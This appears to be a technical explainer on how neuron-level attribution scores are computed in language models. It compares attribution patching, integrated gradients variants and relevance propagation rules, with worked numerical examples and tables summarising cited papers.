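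The evidence that cancellation explains the missed neurons is suggestive but thin. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues patched between a prompt asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. For the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so the cancellation would have to be between different indirect paths.

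Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP\*. They recommend it for single prompt pairs, but they recommend plain attribution patching for MLP neurons when effects are averaged over many pairs. Averaging reduces the benefit of GradDrop because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, and GradDrop still requires a backward pass for every layer.

Neither repair guarantees that nothing important is missing, so the paper also provides a statistical check. The check patches many random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that leave it out. These averages give an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any component outside the top of the list. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are patched together, and it limits only the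 size of a missed effect.

### The choice of target

KL divergence, which can't show a neuron's sign even in real patching, makes first-order estimates useless altogether. It is zero if the output distribution q of the altered run equals the distribution p of the untouched run and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at the untouched run, where its gradient must be zero. We can also see this from its derivative with respect to the logit of token i:

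derivative = q_i − p_i

Before any change, q equals p and this derivative is zero for every token. By the chain rule, the gradient is zero for every neuron, and so is every score, whatever the size of a − b. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ablating a neuron makes them equal. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.37, but attribution patching estimates no change.

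A second-order estimate would not give signs either, because it is proportional to (a − b)² and is never negative. The gradient is usually nonzero if we take it on a counterfactual run and measure the distance to the original output, because the two output distributions already differ before patching.

KL divergence can still measure the effect of real ablations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by gradients of a log probability, then sets groups of neurons to zero and uses KL divergence to measure how much the predictions change. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) takes gradients of a logit difference on the John-and-Mary task and also uses KL divergence only for real ablations.

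Log probabilities have a non-zero gradient, but they saturate when the model is confident. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by 6 logits. If ablating a neuron would turn this lead into a deficit of 2, the right token's log probability would fall by 2.12, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02, for the same reason as in the attention example. Averaging log probability scores over many prompts therefore gives little weight to the prompts on which the model is most certain. With the logit difference as the target, the actual effect is 8, and the final softmax adds no error to the estimate.

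Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the answer as their target. They accept that the logit difference may suit attribution patching better, but point out that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. On John-and-Mary prompts, they found that the choice of target made little difference to how well the estimated ranks matched the real ones. They subtract the target's value in the original run from its value in the patched run, so a positive difference, before they take its magnitude, means that patching made the answer less likely and the component therefore supports it.

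### What absolute values leave out

Many studies rank neurons by the size of the score and ignore its sign. Shilov and colleagues do so in Llama 3.1 8B, where they score neurons at the last token of ten million prompts:

score = |a × g|

Their target is the log probability of the model's top prediction, and they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Taking the absolute values of activation and gradient separately gives the same result, because |a| × |g| = |a × g|. Four different situations then become indistinguishable:

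| Activation | Gradient | Signed score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +6 | 6 |
| −2 | −3 | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | 6 |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | 6 |

The signed score separates the first two rows from the last two, and the sign of the activation separates the rows within each pair.

One group that Shilov and colleagues found consists of two neurons in layer 29. On the prompt "we could conceivably give", the model's top prediction is "fractions", with a probability of 0.21. Without the two neurons, the probability rises to 0.74. By the convention used here, their joint effect on the log probability is −1.26, so they oppose the top prediction. A score that ignored the sign would rank them alongside neurons that promote the prediction just as strongly.

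A neuron that suppresses a word can still have a positive score, because suppressing a rival of the top prediction raises the top prediction's probability. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label the groups by function, and it labeled 19.5% of them as token suppression. We can't infer from that figure how many neurons had negative scores.

Absolute scores are still useful for finding neurons worth studying, because a large negative effect matters as much as a large positive one. Shilov and colleagues compared several scores by counting the prompts that had at least one group that passed their ablation tests, using the ten thousand groups that covered the most prompts.

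| Score | Share of prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, log probability of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Activation × gradient, log probability of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Groups with shuffled neurons | 2.91% |

Activation alone did no better than shuffled groups, but combining activation with the gradient worked much better than either alone. The choice of target mattered less. The ablation tests measure only how much the output changes, so they cannot show whether the signs would have been right.

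If the baseline isn't zero, it also matters whether absolute values are taken before or after subtracting. For a gated neuron with an activation of 2 on the original prompt and −2 on the counterfactual, the change is 4, but taking absolute values first would make it zero.

When researchers average over prompts, it again matters whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate first. Elimadi scores features from a sparse autoencoder, which are learned directions in the model's activations, and averages the signed scores before ranking the features by the absolute value of the result. A component that scores +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest gets 1 from the first procedure and 0 from the second.

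Elimadi reports that 343 features account for 90% of the total absolute attribution in a standard GPT-2 Small, compared with 276 in a version trained to resist adversarial inputs. These counts show how concentrated the scores are, but not how many features it takes to produce 90% of the logit difference, because an absolute total ignores cancellation between positive and negative scores. If one feature scores +5 and another −4, the absolute total is 9, although together they raise the target by an estimated 1.

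## What changes when gradients are averaged along a path?

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the gradient at one end of a change differs greatly from the gradient over the rest of it. In the saturated attention head from the last section, the gradient at the original value was almost zero, but the attention weight fell steeply further on. Integrated gradients (IG) instead uses the average gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual value.

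### Integrated gradients for inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the coordinates of token embeddings. Let x be the actual input and x′ a baseline input, for example a black image or the embeddings of a counterfactual prompt. We move every coordinate at once along a straight line, so that a fraction α of the way along, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of coordinate i is then

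score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of g_i(α) as α goes from 0 to 1

where g_i(α) is the derivative of the target with respect to coordinate i at that point.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the effect of averaging with a target that rises and then goes flat, m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the target rises from 0 to 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so a gradient taken there gives a score of zero. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Averaging also corrects estimates that are too large. If m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and the input is 1.1, the target is 0.1, but gradient times input gives 1.1. Integrated gradients, with the same baseline of 0, gives 0.1.

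The scores always add up to the change in the target. By the chain rule, as α increases, the target changes at the rate

g_1(α) × (x_1 − x′_1) + g_2(α) × (x_2 − x′_2) + …

Adding up this rate over the whole path gives m(x) − m(x′), and adding up each input's term separately gives that input's score. For the product of two inputs, 2 and 3, with a baseline of zero, the average gradients are 1.5 and 1, so each input scores 3 and the scores add up to the product, 6. Gradient times input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12.

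Every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, but the split between inputs depends on the path. If we raise the first input to 2 and then the second to 3, the product stays at zero until the second input moves, so the second gets all 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they show with an example that the choice can still be debatable. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first, while averaging over the possible orders of changing one input at a time gives each a half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and they give four other sets of conditions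 that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### Three versions for internal neurons

We can set an input to any value on the line, but earlier layers determine a neuron's activation. If we interpolate the prompt, the activation follows its own curve and may not move steadily towards its final value. We can also interpolate the activation directly and leave the prompt unchanged. Researchers have done both, but they disagree on how to multiply the gradient by the change.

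| Version | What we interpolate | What stays fixed | What the exact scores of one MLP layer add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The token embeddings | Only the weights, since all activations respond | The part of the target's change that passes through these neurons |
| IG-inputs | The token embeddings | Only the weights, since all activations respond | No fixed total |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | The neuron's activation | The prompt and everything the neuron doesn't influence | No fixed total |
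| IG-activations, a whole layer at once | All activations in the layer | The prompt and everything the layer doesn't influence | The effect of patching the whole layer |

Conductance comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. They take each input's integrated gradients score, use the chain rule to find the part that flows through the neuron, and add up these parts over all inputs. They found this slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs simplifies. In n steps from the baseline input to the actual one, it becomes

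conductance ≈ g(1) × [a(1) − a(0)] + g(2) × [a(2) − a(1)] + … + g(n) × [a(n) − a(n−1)]

where a(k) is the neuron's activation at step k and g(k) is the gradient there. Each gradient is multiplied by the change in activation during its own step.

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the conductances of a hidden layer add up to the full change in the target, provided all information passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around the MLP block, so the block's neurons account for only part of the change and the residual stream accounts for the rest.

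IG-inputs is the version in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They use it to score connections between components, but the formula for a single neuron is analogous:

IG-inputs = [a(x) − a(x′)] × average of g(α)

Their signs match the convention here because they reverse the order of subtraction and also negate the target. The prompt follows the same path as for conductance, but IG-inputs averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. Arora and colleagues, in their paper on sparse neuron circuits, consider this a misspecified path integral that approximates conductance well if the activation changes at a roughly constant rate along the path.

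We can write the discrepancy exactly. If v(α) is the speed at which the activation changes, its average over the path is the total change, so

conductance − IG-inputs = average of (g × v) − (average of g) × (average of v)

The right-hand side is the covariance of gradient and speed along the path. It is zero if either is constant, and large if the neuron's activation changes mostly where the gradient is unusually high or low. This can easily happen with ReLU neurons because they may stay at zero for much of the path. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 for the first half, where its gradient is −3, and rises steadily to 2 in the second half, where its gradient is +1. Its conductance is 2 × 1 = +2. The average gradient is −1, so IG-inputs gives 2 × (−1) = −2, because it includes the gradient from the first half, where the activation didn't change.

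Conductance isn't necessarily a better estimate of the effect of patching, though. If a neuron has the same activation on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, and IG-inputs correctly gives zero. But if that neuron's activation rises by 1 along the path where the gradient is 2, then falls back by 1 where the gradient is 1, its conductance is 2 − 1 = +1. Conductance describes how the neuron transmits the effect of moving from one input to the other, while patching measures the effect of replacing its activation.

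The early experiments fit this distinction. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters (groups of neurons that share weights) in an image classifier on 100 images, then disabled each filter separately. The effects correlated 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They consider the test biased towards gradient times activation, because removing one filter at a time resembles a gradient. The baselines may matter too, since disabling a filter sets it to zero, while conductance compares it with its value on a baseline image. Conductance did better in a different test, where classifiers that used only the five highest-scoring filters averaged 68.9% accuracy when conductance chose the filters and 56.9% when gradient times activation did.

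### When integrated gradients equals patching

IG-activations, the version that Marks and colleagues use, interpolates the activation and leaves the prompt alone. For a single neuron with an original activation a and a replacement b, the score is

IG-activations = (a − b) × average of g with the activation set to b + α(a − b)

Computed exactly, this is the effect of patching the neuron. Let m(t) be the target on the original prompt when we set the neuron to t. As α increases, t changes at the constant rate a − b, so the target changes at the rate (a − b) × g. The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a rate of change gives the total change:

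(a − b) × average of g = m(a) − m(b)

Setting the neuron to *a* leaves the run unchanged, so the right-hand side is the noising effect defined earlier. The equality holds however strongly the target curves, provided it has no jumps; ReLU's kinks are allowed. It therefore also holds under saturation and cancellation. For the neuron with a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, exact integration gives 0.2.

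The equality alone doesn't reduce computation. For one neuron, integrated gradients with ten steps needs ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate a value that one patched forward pass gives exactly. It saves computation only if we interpolate many neurons together, and then the proof no longer applies to each of them. Arora and colleagues write their formula for one neuron at a time, but they report using ten backward passes, which is too few to interpolate each of a model's neurons separately.

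The proof fails because each neuron's gradient now comes from a run in which the other neurons' activations have also changed. If the target is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, integrating along one neuron's path while the other stays fixed gives 6, the same as patching. If both move together from zero, each gets 3. For the earlier gate "A or B", where noising either input alone has no effect, interpolating both gives each a score of 0.5. The joint scores add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, so each score is a neuron's share of that effect rather than the effect of patching it alone. The two are equal when the neurons don't interact.

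Interpolating several layers together also blocks some of the earlier layers' effects. If we set a neuron in layer 8 to a chosen value, a neuron in layer 3 can no longer influence the target through it. Marks and colleagues therefore interpolate together only components that don't depend on one another, and work through the model one block at a time. Hanna and colleagues also tested a variant from a circuit-finding library that interpolates all components at once. The resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour less well than those from IG-inputs on five of six tasks.

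Averaging gradients along a path makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero on the untouched run but generally not zero elsewhere on the path. KL divergence still can't show a neuron's sign.

### The number of steps

A computer can't average over infinitely many points, so it averages over a finite number of steps. The attention head from the last section, whose raw score fell from 6 to −2, shows how much this can matter. Hanna and colleagues space their points evenly and include the original end of the path but not the counterfactual end, while Marks and colleagues do the reverse. For this head, the two conventions give these estimates of the fall in attention weight:

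| Steps | Including the original end | Including the counterfactual end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| 50 | 0.870 | 0.886 |
| Exact | 0.878 | 0.878 |

With one step, each estimate is ordinary attribution patching with the gradient from one end of the path. The error depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the path, as *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives. Once the steps are small, doubling their number roughly halves the error. Sampling points at random instead gives the right answer on average but adds noise. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes this method, called Expected Gradients, among its baselines.

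Recommended step counts for scoring inputs vary widely. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it is highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. The error levelled off at around 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed more, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its baseline inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

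Researchers who score internal components use far fewer steps. Marks and colleagues take 10, and Hanna and colleagues take 5 after finding that circuits from 3 to 50 steps preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. Hanna and colleagues suggest that few steps are enough because a prompt and its counterfactual are probably much closer together than an image and a black square, and because finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores. Averaging just the gradients at the two ends did about as well as their full method on five of the six tasks, so the quality of these circuits is weak evidence of how accurate the integration was. Scores that are good enough to find a circuit may therefore not be accurate enough to rank individual neurons.

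Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* that the number of integration steps can drastically change the scores, and they recommend choosing it separately for each example. In a related Japanese paper, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, they report that the usual way of choosing the number gives more than half of examples too many steps and some too few.

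Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking whether the scores add up to the change in the target, and adding steps if they don't. For inputs, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two is exactly the numerical error of the whole integral. But errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum, so a small gap doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. With IG-activations, the corresponding check is to patch the whole layer and compare the effect with the sum of its scores. IG-inputs has no such check for neurons, because even its exact scores need not add up to any particular value.

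Adding steps also can't remove an error that arises because the method measures something other than the effect being predicted. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used the simplified form of conductance to predict the effect of resetting the 10% of a layer's neurons that had changed most. In the first layer they tested, the average error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100, compared with 457.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation. They warn against generalising from this result, since a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation.

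### Cost and unrealistic activations

Conductance and IG-inputs can score every neuron from the same set of interpolated prompts, so ten steps take about ten forward and ten backward passes. IG-activations repeats its steps for each layer. For the 32 MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps per layer take 320 forward and 320 backward passes, while attribution patching needs a single backward pass.

The model may also never reach the intermediate points on real text. There is usually no token halfway between the embeddings of two names such as "John" and "Mary". Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that moving all the words of a sentence at once can produce inputs with no clear meaning or a very different meaning from the original. If Nanda is right that GPT-2 Small doesn't behave smoothly between tokens, the gradients there may be poor evidence about how the model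 processes either prompt.

IG-activations avoids input embeddings that match no real word, but interpolating a whole layer can still create combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. These intermediate states affect how the total attribution is divided among the layer's neurons, but not the total itself. With IG-inputs, the intermediate states can change the total as well. With exact integration for a single neuron, they have no effect, because the score depends only on the two endpoints.

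## How does relevance propagation compute its scores?

Relevance propagation takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients takes several because it averages the gradient over a path. Relevance propagation first divides the target among the components that feed directly into it, then divides each component's share among that component's inputs, and continues back towards the start of the model. The first division is also used alone, as a method called direct logit attribution.

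### Direct logit attribution

At the last token, the final residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs and the outputs of all the neurons at that position. The model normalises this sum and takes its dot product with a vector for each vocabulary item. With RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama models, the logit of the answer is

logit = (u · r) / s, with s = √(ε + mean of the squared coordinates of r)

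Here r is the final residual stream and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector u is the answer's own vector, with the normalisation layer's learned scaling factors multiplied in. If we hold the divisor s at its value on the prompt, the logit is a plain sum, and each neuron supplies one term:

direct score = a × (u · output vector) / s

A neuron with an activation of 4, a dot product of 1.5 and a divisor of 3 has a score of +2. To explain a logit difference, we replace u with the difference between the two answers' vectors. The terms add up exactly to the target if we count any bias, such as the one towards "John" in Nanda's example, as a separate term.

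Direct logit attribution doesn't account for how later layers respond. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes +2 in the answer's direction, and a neuron in layer 20 detects this and writes −2. Their scores of +2 and −2 correctly add up to zero, but removing the layer 5 neuron would leave the answer's logit unchanged because the layer 20 neuron would no longer write −2. The method also gives zero to any neuron that acts only through later components, including every neuron at an earlier token.

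### From image classifiers to transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) continues the division through the later layers. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to trace an image classifier's prediction back to single pixels. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) sets out the general idea, every unit in a layer has a relevance R, and the total must stay the same from one layer to the next:

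sum of R over a layer's inputs = sum of R over its outputs

This is conservation. Many ways of dividing the total satisfy it, so the method also needs a rule for each type of operation.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP to score attention heads in a transformer, and stopped the propagation at the layer that contained them. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) then proved that ordinary gradients break conservation in attention and normalisation, and proposed a rule for each. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), these early versions lacked a rule for the activation function inside the MLP. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) covered the remaining operations in *AttnLRP* and applied the method to individual neurons. They changed the model's answer to the prompt "Ice bears live in the" from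 "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by disabling one neuron and activating others.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues brought the method into circuit research as RelP, or relevance patching. They kept the formula for attribution patching and replaced the gradient g with a propagation coefficient ρ (rho):

RelP score = (a − b) × ρ

With a baseline of zero, this is a × ρ, the neuron's relevance.

### Rules as edited gradients

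None of this requires a separate algorithm, because gradient times activation is already a propagation rule. Ali and colleagues show this by inserting it into the chain rule. If an operation turns inputs x into outputs y, the relevance of input i is

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) × (x_i / y_j) × R(y_j)

where Σ_j means a sum over all outputs. We can therefore check each operation for conservation separately and change the gradient only where conservation fails. The change is usually a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat some value as a constant during the backward pass. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, this takes one call to a function named `detach`.

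Arora and colleagues call the result a replacement model. Its forward pass is identical to the original model's, but its backward pass uses the edited gradients. The constants come from the prompt, so every prompt has its own replacement model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same shortcut for transformers that forecast time series, but then averages the absolute values of the scores, which discards their signs.

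A theorem of Euler's shows which operations need editing. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all of its inputs by α multiplies its output by α^k:

f(αx) = α^k × f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α to 1 gives

x_1 × ∂f/∂x_1 + x_2 × ∂f/∂x_2 + … = k × f(x)

The left-hand side is the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores. This sum equals the output only when k is 1.

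| Operation | Degree k | What gradient times input adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without a bias | 1 | The output |
| ReLU | 1 | The output |
| Normalisation, ignoring ε | 0 | Zero |
| Product of two inputs | 2 | Twice the output |

SiLU (another name for Swish), GELU and softmax have no degree at all, because scaling their inputs doesn't simply rescale their outputs.

### Linear layers and biases

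A linear layer computes each output z_j as a sum of terms W_ji × x_i, usually plus a bias b_j. The basic rule, called the 0-rule, gives each input a share in proportion to its term:

R_i = Σ_j (W_ji × x_i / z_j) × R_j

This is the same as gradient times input, so the backward pass needs no change. Two variants reduce noise. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j, so that the shares don't explode when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The γ-rule favours positive contributions. In its usual form, for inputs that are never negative, it multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares:

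R_i = Σ_j (V_ji × x_i / Σ_k V_jk × x_k) × R_j, with V = (1 + γ) × W if W is positive, and V = W otherwise

The following scores are for two inputs that contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, whose relevance is also 2. In practice ε would be far smaller than 0.5.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |

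The γ-rule is a poor choice for a signed ranking because it shrinks negative scores more than positive ones, which understates the influence of neurons that oppose the target. It is rare in work on language models. Achtibat and colleagues use it only for image models because they saw no noise in language models, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the 0-rule.

A bias also receives relevance. If the output in the example has a bias of 1, then z and R are both 3. The inputs still score 3 and −1, and the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, so they count this relevance as preserved, but it never reaches the layer below. Achtibat and colleagues mention the alternative of dividing it equally among the inputs, which would give 3.5 and −0.5. The input scores then sum to R again, but a score can change sign. An input that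 contributes −0.3 would score +0.2, although it lowers the output.

### Normalisation

Under ordinary gradients, almost all relevance disappears in a normalisation layer. For LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction that survives is

ε / (ε + variance)

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, this is about 0.001%. Their remedy, the LN-rule, is to treat the divisor as a constant:

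y_i = (x_i − mean) / constant(√(ε + variance))

For RMSNorm the formula is the same without the subtraction. What remains is linear, so the 0-rule applies and the relevance survives.

A two-number example shows the rule's advantages and drawbacks. RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by √12.5, or about 3.54, so the first output is about 0.85. The table gives three scores for each input's effect on that output.

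| Score | First input (3) | Second input (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Frozen divisor | +0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Effect of zero ablation | +0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

The second input affects the first output only through the divisor. Setting it to zero would shrink the divisor to 2.12 and raise the output to 1.41, so its real effect is −0.57. The gradient score is close to this value for the second input but too low for the first. Freezing the divisor gives the exact effect of the first input but assigns the second a score of zero.

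A single neuron in a real model usually changes the divisor much less than this. The true gradient still includes that small effect, which is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' warning about freezing the divisor.

### Activation functions

An activation function such as SiLU has one input and one output, so conservation leaves only one possible rule, which is to pass the relevance on unchanged:

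R(input) = R(output)

To implement this identity rule, we replace the slope of the function with the ratio of output to input. SiLU is x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1, so it is enough to treat sigmoid(x) as a constant. GELU has the same form with a different step. Li and Subramani give the general version for any activation function σ that is smooth and zero at zero:

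σ(x) = x × constant(σ(x) / x)

At x = 0, where the ratio is undefined, they use the ordinary slope.

Relevance propagation can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient's. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, then climbs back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. At an input of −2, its value is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09.

Gradient times input: −2 × (−0.09) = +0.18

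Identity rule: −2 × 0.12 = −0.24

Actual change from zero: −0.24

The rule is exact here because the ratio σ(x)/x is the average slope between 0 and x. It therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients for this one operation, without extra steps.

That advantage depends on the baseline being zero. If an input falls from 2 to 1, SiLU falls by 1.03. The slope at 2 predicts a fall of 1.09 and the ratio at 2 predicts 0.88, so the ordinary gradient is closer. But if the input changes from −2 to a counterfactual value of 1, SiLU rises by 0.97. The ratio at −2 predicts a rise of 0.36, while the gradient there predicts a fall of 0.27.

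For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the identity rule makes no difference in ReLU models. In particular, it doesn't help when a patch would switch on a later neuron that is currently off.

These errors arise in the later neurons that the scored neuron acts through, not at the scored neuron itself, because we take its activation after its own nonlinearity. For a neuron in the last MLP block at the last token, the only nonlinear step left before the logits is the final normalisation. Such a neuron's RelP score equals its direct logit attribution if the rules freeze the normalisation's divisor, the baseline is zero and the target is a logit.

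### Attention

An attention head's output at position j is

y_j = Σ_i p_ij × x_i

Here p_ij is the weight that position j gives to x_i, the contents of position i. The contents also help to determine the weights, so they influence the output in two ways. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input then breaks conservation. If the contents and the raw attention scores both average to zero, the surplus is

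2 × Σ_j Cov_j(raw scores, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

where f is the target and Cov_j is the covariance across tokens, weighted by position j's attention. It is zero if the raw scores have nothing to do with the contents, which is unlikely because the head computes the scores from the contents.

The attention-head rule, or AH-rule, treats the attention weights p_ij as constants, which makes the head a linear layer. It therefore leaves out any effect that comes from changing those weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. The first would add 5 to the target if it received all the attention, and the second would add 1. A neuron raises the first token's raw score from 0 to 2.2, which increases that token's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, and has no other effect.

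Target with the neuron: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Target without it: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

Removing the neuron would lower the target by 1.6. With the attention weights frozen, its score is zero, and the tokens' contents receive the whole 4.6. Activation times the ordinary gradient gives 0.79, about half of the real effect, because the softmax is already fairly saturated. Leaving out effects on attention matters for behaviours like the John-and-Mary task, where some heads help mainly by directing other heads' attention.

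Achtibat and colleagues keep the softmax in the backward pass. If x_i is a raw score, s_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, their rule is

R(x_i) = x_i × (R_i − s_i × Σ_j R_j)

They also divide the relevance of each weight-times-content product equally between its two factors. In the example, half of the 4.6 goes to the contents, and the two weights get 2.25 and 0.05. The first raw score then receives 2.2 × (2.25 − 0.9 × 2.3), or about 0.40, which is divided between the queries and keys. The remaining 1.9 of the weights' 2.3 reaches no input. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, because softmax gives equal weights, rather than zero, when all of its inputs are zero. They consider this better than enforcing strict conservation, which they found numerically unstable in most variants. Under their rule, a neuron that directs attention gets some credit with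 the right sign, but in this example much less than its real effect.

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules, separately and together, on input tokens and graph nodes in nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they started from a sentence of blank tokens, restored the real words in order from highest score to lowest, and recorded the average probability of the correct class. Averaged over the nine datasets, the result was 0.728 for gradient times input, 0.737 with frozen attention weights, 0.777 with frozen normalisation and 0.783 with both. Freezing normalisation therefore produced most of the improvement. Because the tests scored inputs, they are only indirect evidence about neurons.

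### Gated products and the half rule

Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, both of which are linear in the MLP's input x. With the sigmoid of the SiLU held constant at c, the activation is

h(x) = c × (w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Doubling x doubles both brackets and quadruples h, so h is homogeneous of degree 2. By Euler's theorem, the gradient times input scores add up to 2h. For example, if the brackets are 2 and 3, the constant is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 and h is 5.28. The gate's side and the other side each get a gradient times input score of 5.28, and the unrounded scores add up to 10.57.

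The half rule divides the gradient through the product by two:

h = ½ × (product) + ½ × constant(product)

The value of h is unchanged, but the backward pass sends gradient through only half of it, so each side scores 2.64 and conservation holds. Integrated gradients split the product of 2 and 3 the same way, into two equal parts of 3. Arora and colleagues justify the rule with this theorem. Without the rule, every gated MLP on a path would double that path's score, so a path through ten of them would score 1,024 times too high.

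When a product is split among its factors, each factor's share is smaller than the effect of removing that factor, which here would be the full 5.28.

### When do the scores add up?

With all these rules in place, the replacement model conserves relevance under several conditions. One is that the scores include everything that carries information past a given point in the model. For an MLP block, this means adding the scores of its neurons at all token positions to those of the residual stream that bypasses it.

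For the input scores to sum to the model's output, the model must also have no biases, or we must count the biases' shares. Arora and colleagues' equations for Llama contain no biases, but GPT-2 and Pythia have them in almost every layer. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the output in two small transformers. With their rules, the sum was close to the output, and they attributed the remaining gaps to biases. With gradient times input, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output on a digit-recognition task.

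The baseline must also be zero for the scores to add up to the target. With a counterfactual baseline, the scores (a − b) × ρ add up to the target minus the value obtained by applying the frozen coefficients to the counterfactual activations. This value generally differs from the model's real output on the counterfactual prompt, because the model's attention weights, divisors and activation ratios change with the prompt.

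Finally, the target has to be linear in the logits. Li and Subramani use the log probability of the answer, which is not linear. With two plausible tokens whose logits are 6 and 0, the log probability of the first is −0.0025, but the logits times their gradients add up to +0.015. LRP could divide up the −0.0025 directly, but computing the scores with an edited gradient does not do this.

Conservation does not guarantee that the individual scores are useful. Direct logit attribution satisfies it perfectly, but gives a score of +2 to a neuron whose output a later layer erases.

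### Different scores under the same name

Papers that use RelP don't all apply the same rules. In this table, "ordinary" means that the backward pass uses the unedited gradient.

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Frozen divisor | Frozen divisor | Frozen divisor | Frozen divisor |
| Activation function | Ordinary | Identity rule | Identity rule | Identity rule |
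| Attention weights | Frozen | Ordinary | Frozen | Frozen |
| Gated product | Ordinary | Half rule | Half rule | Half rule |

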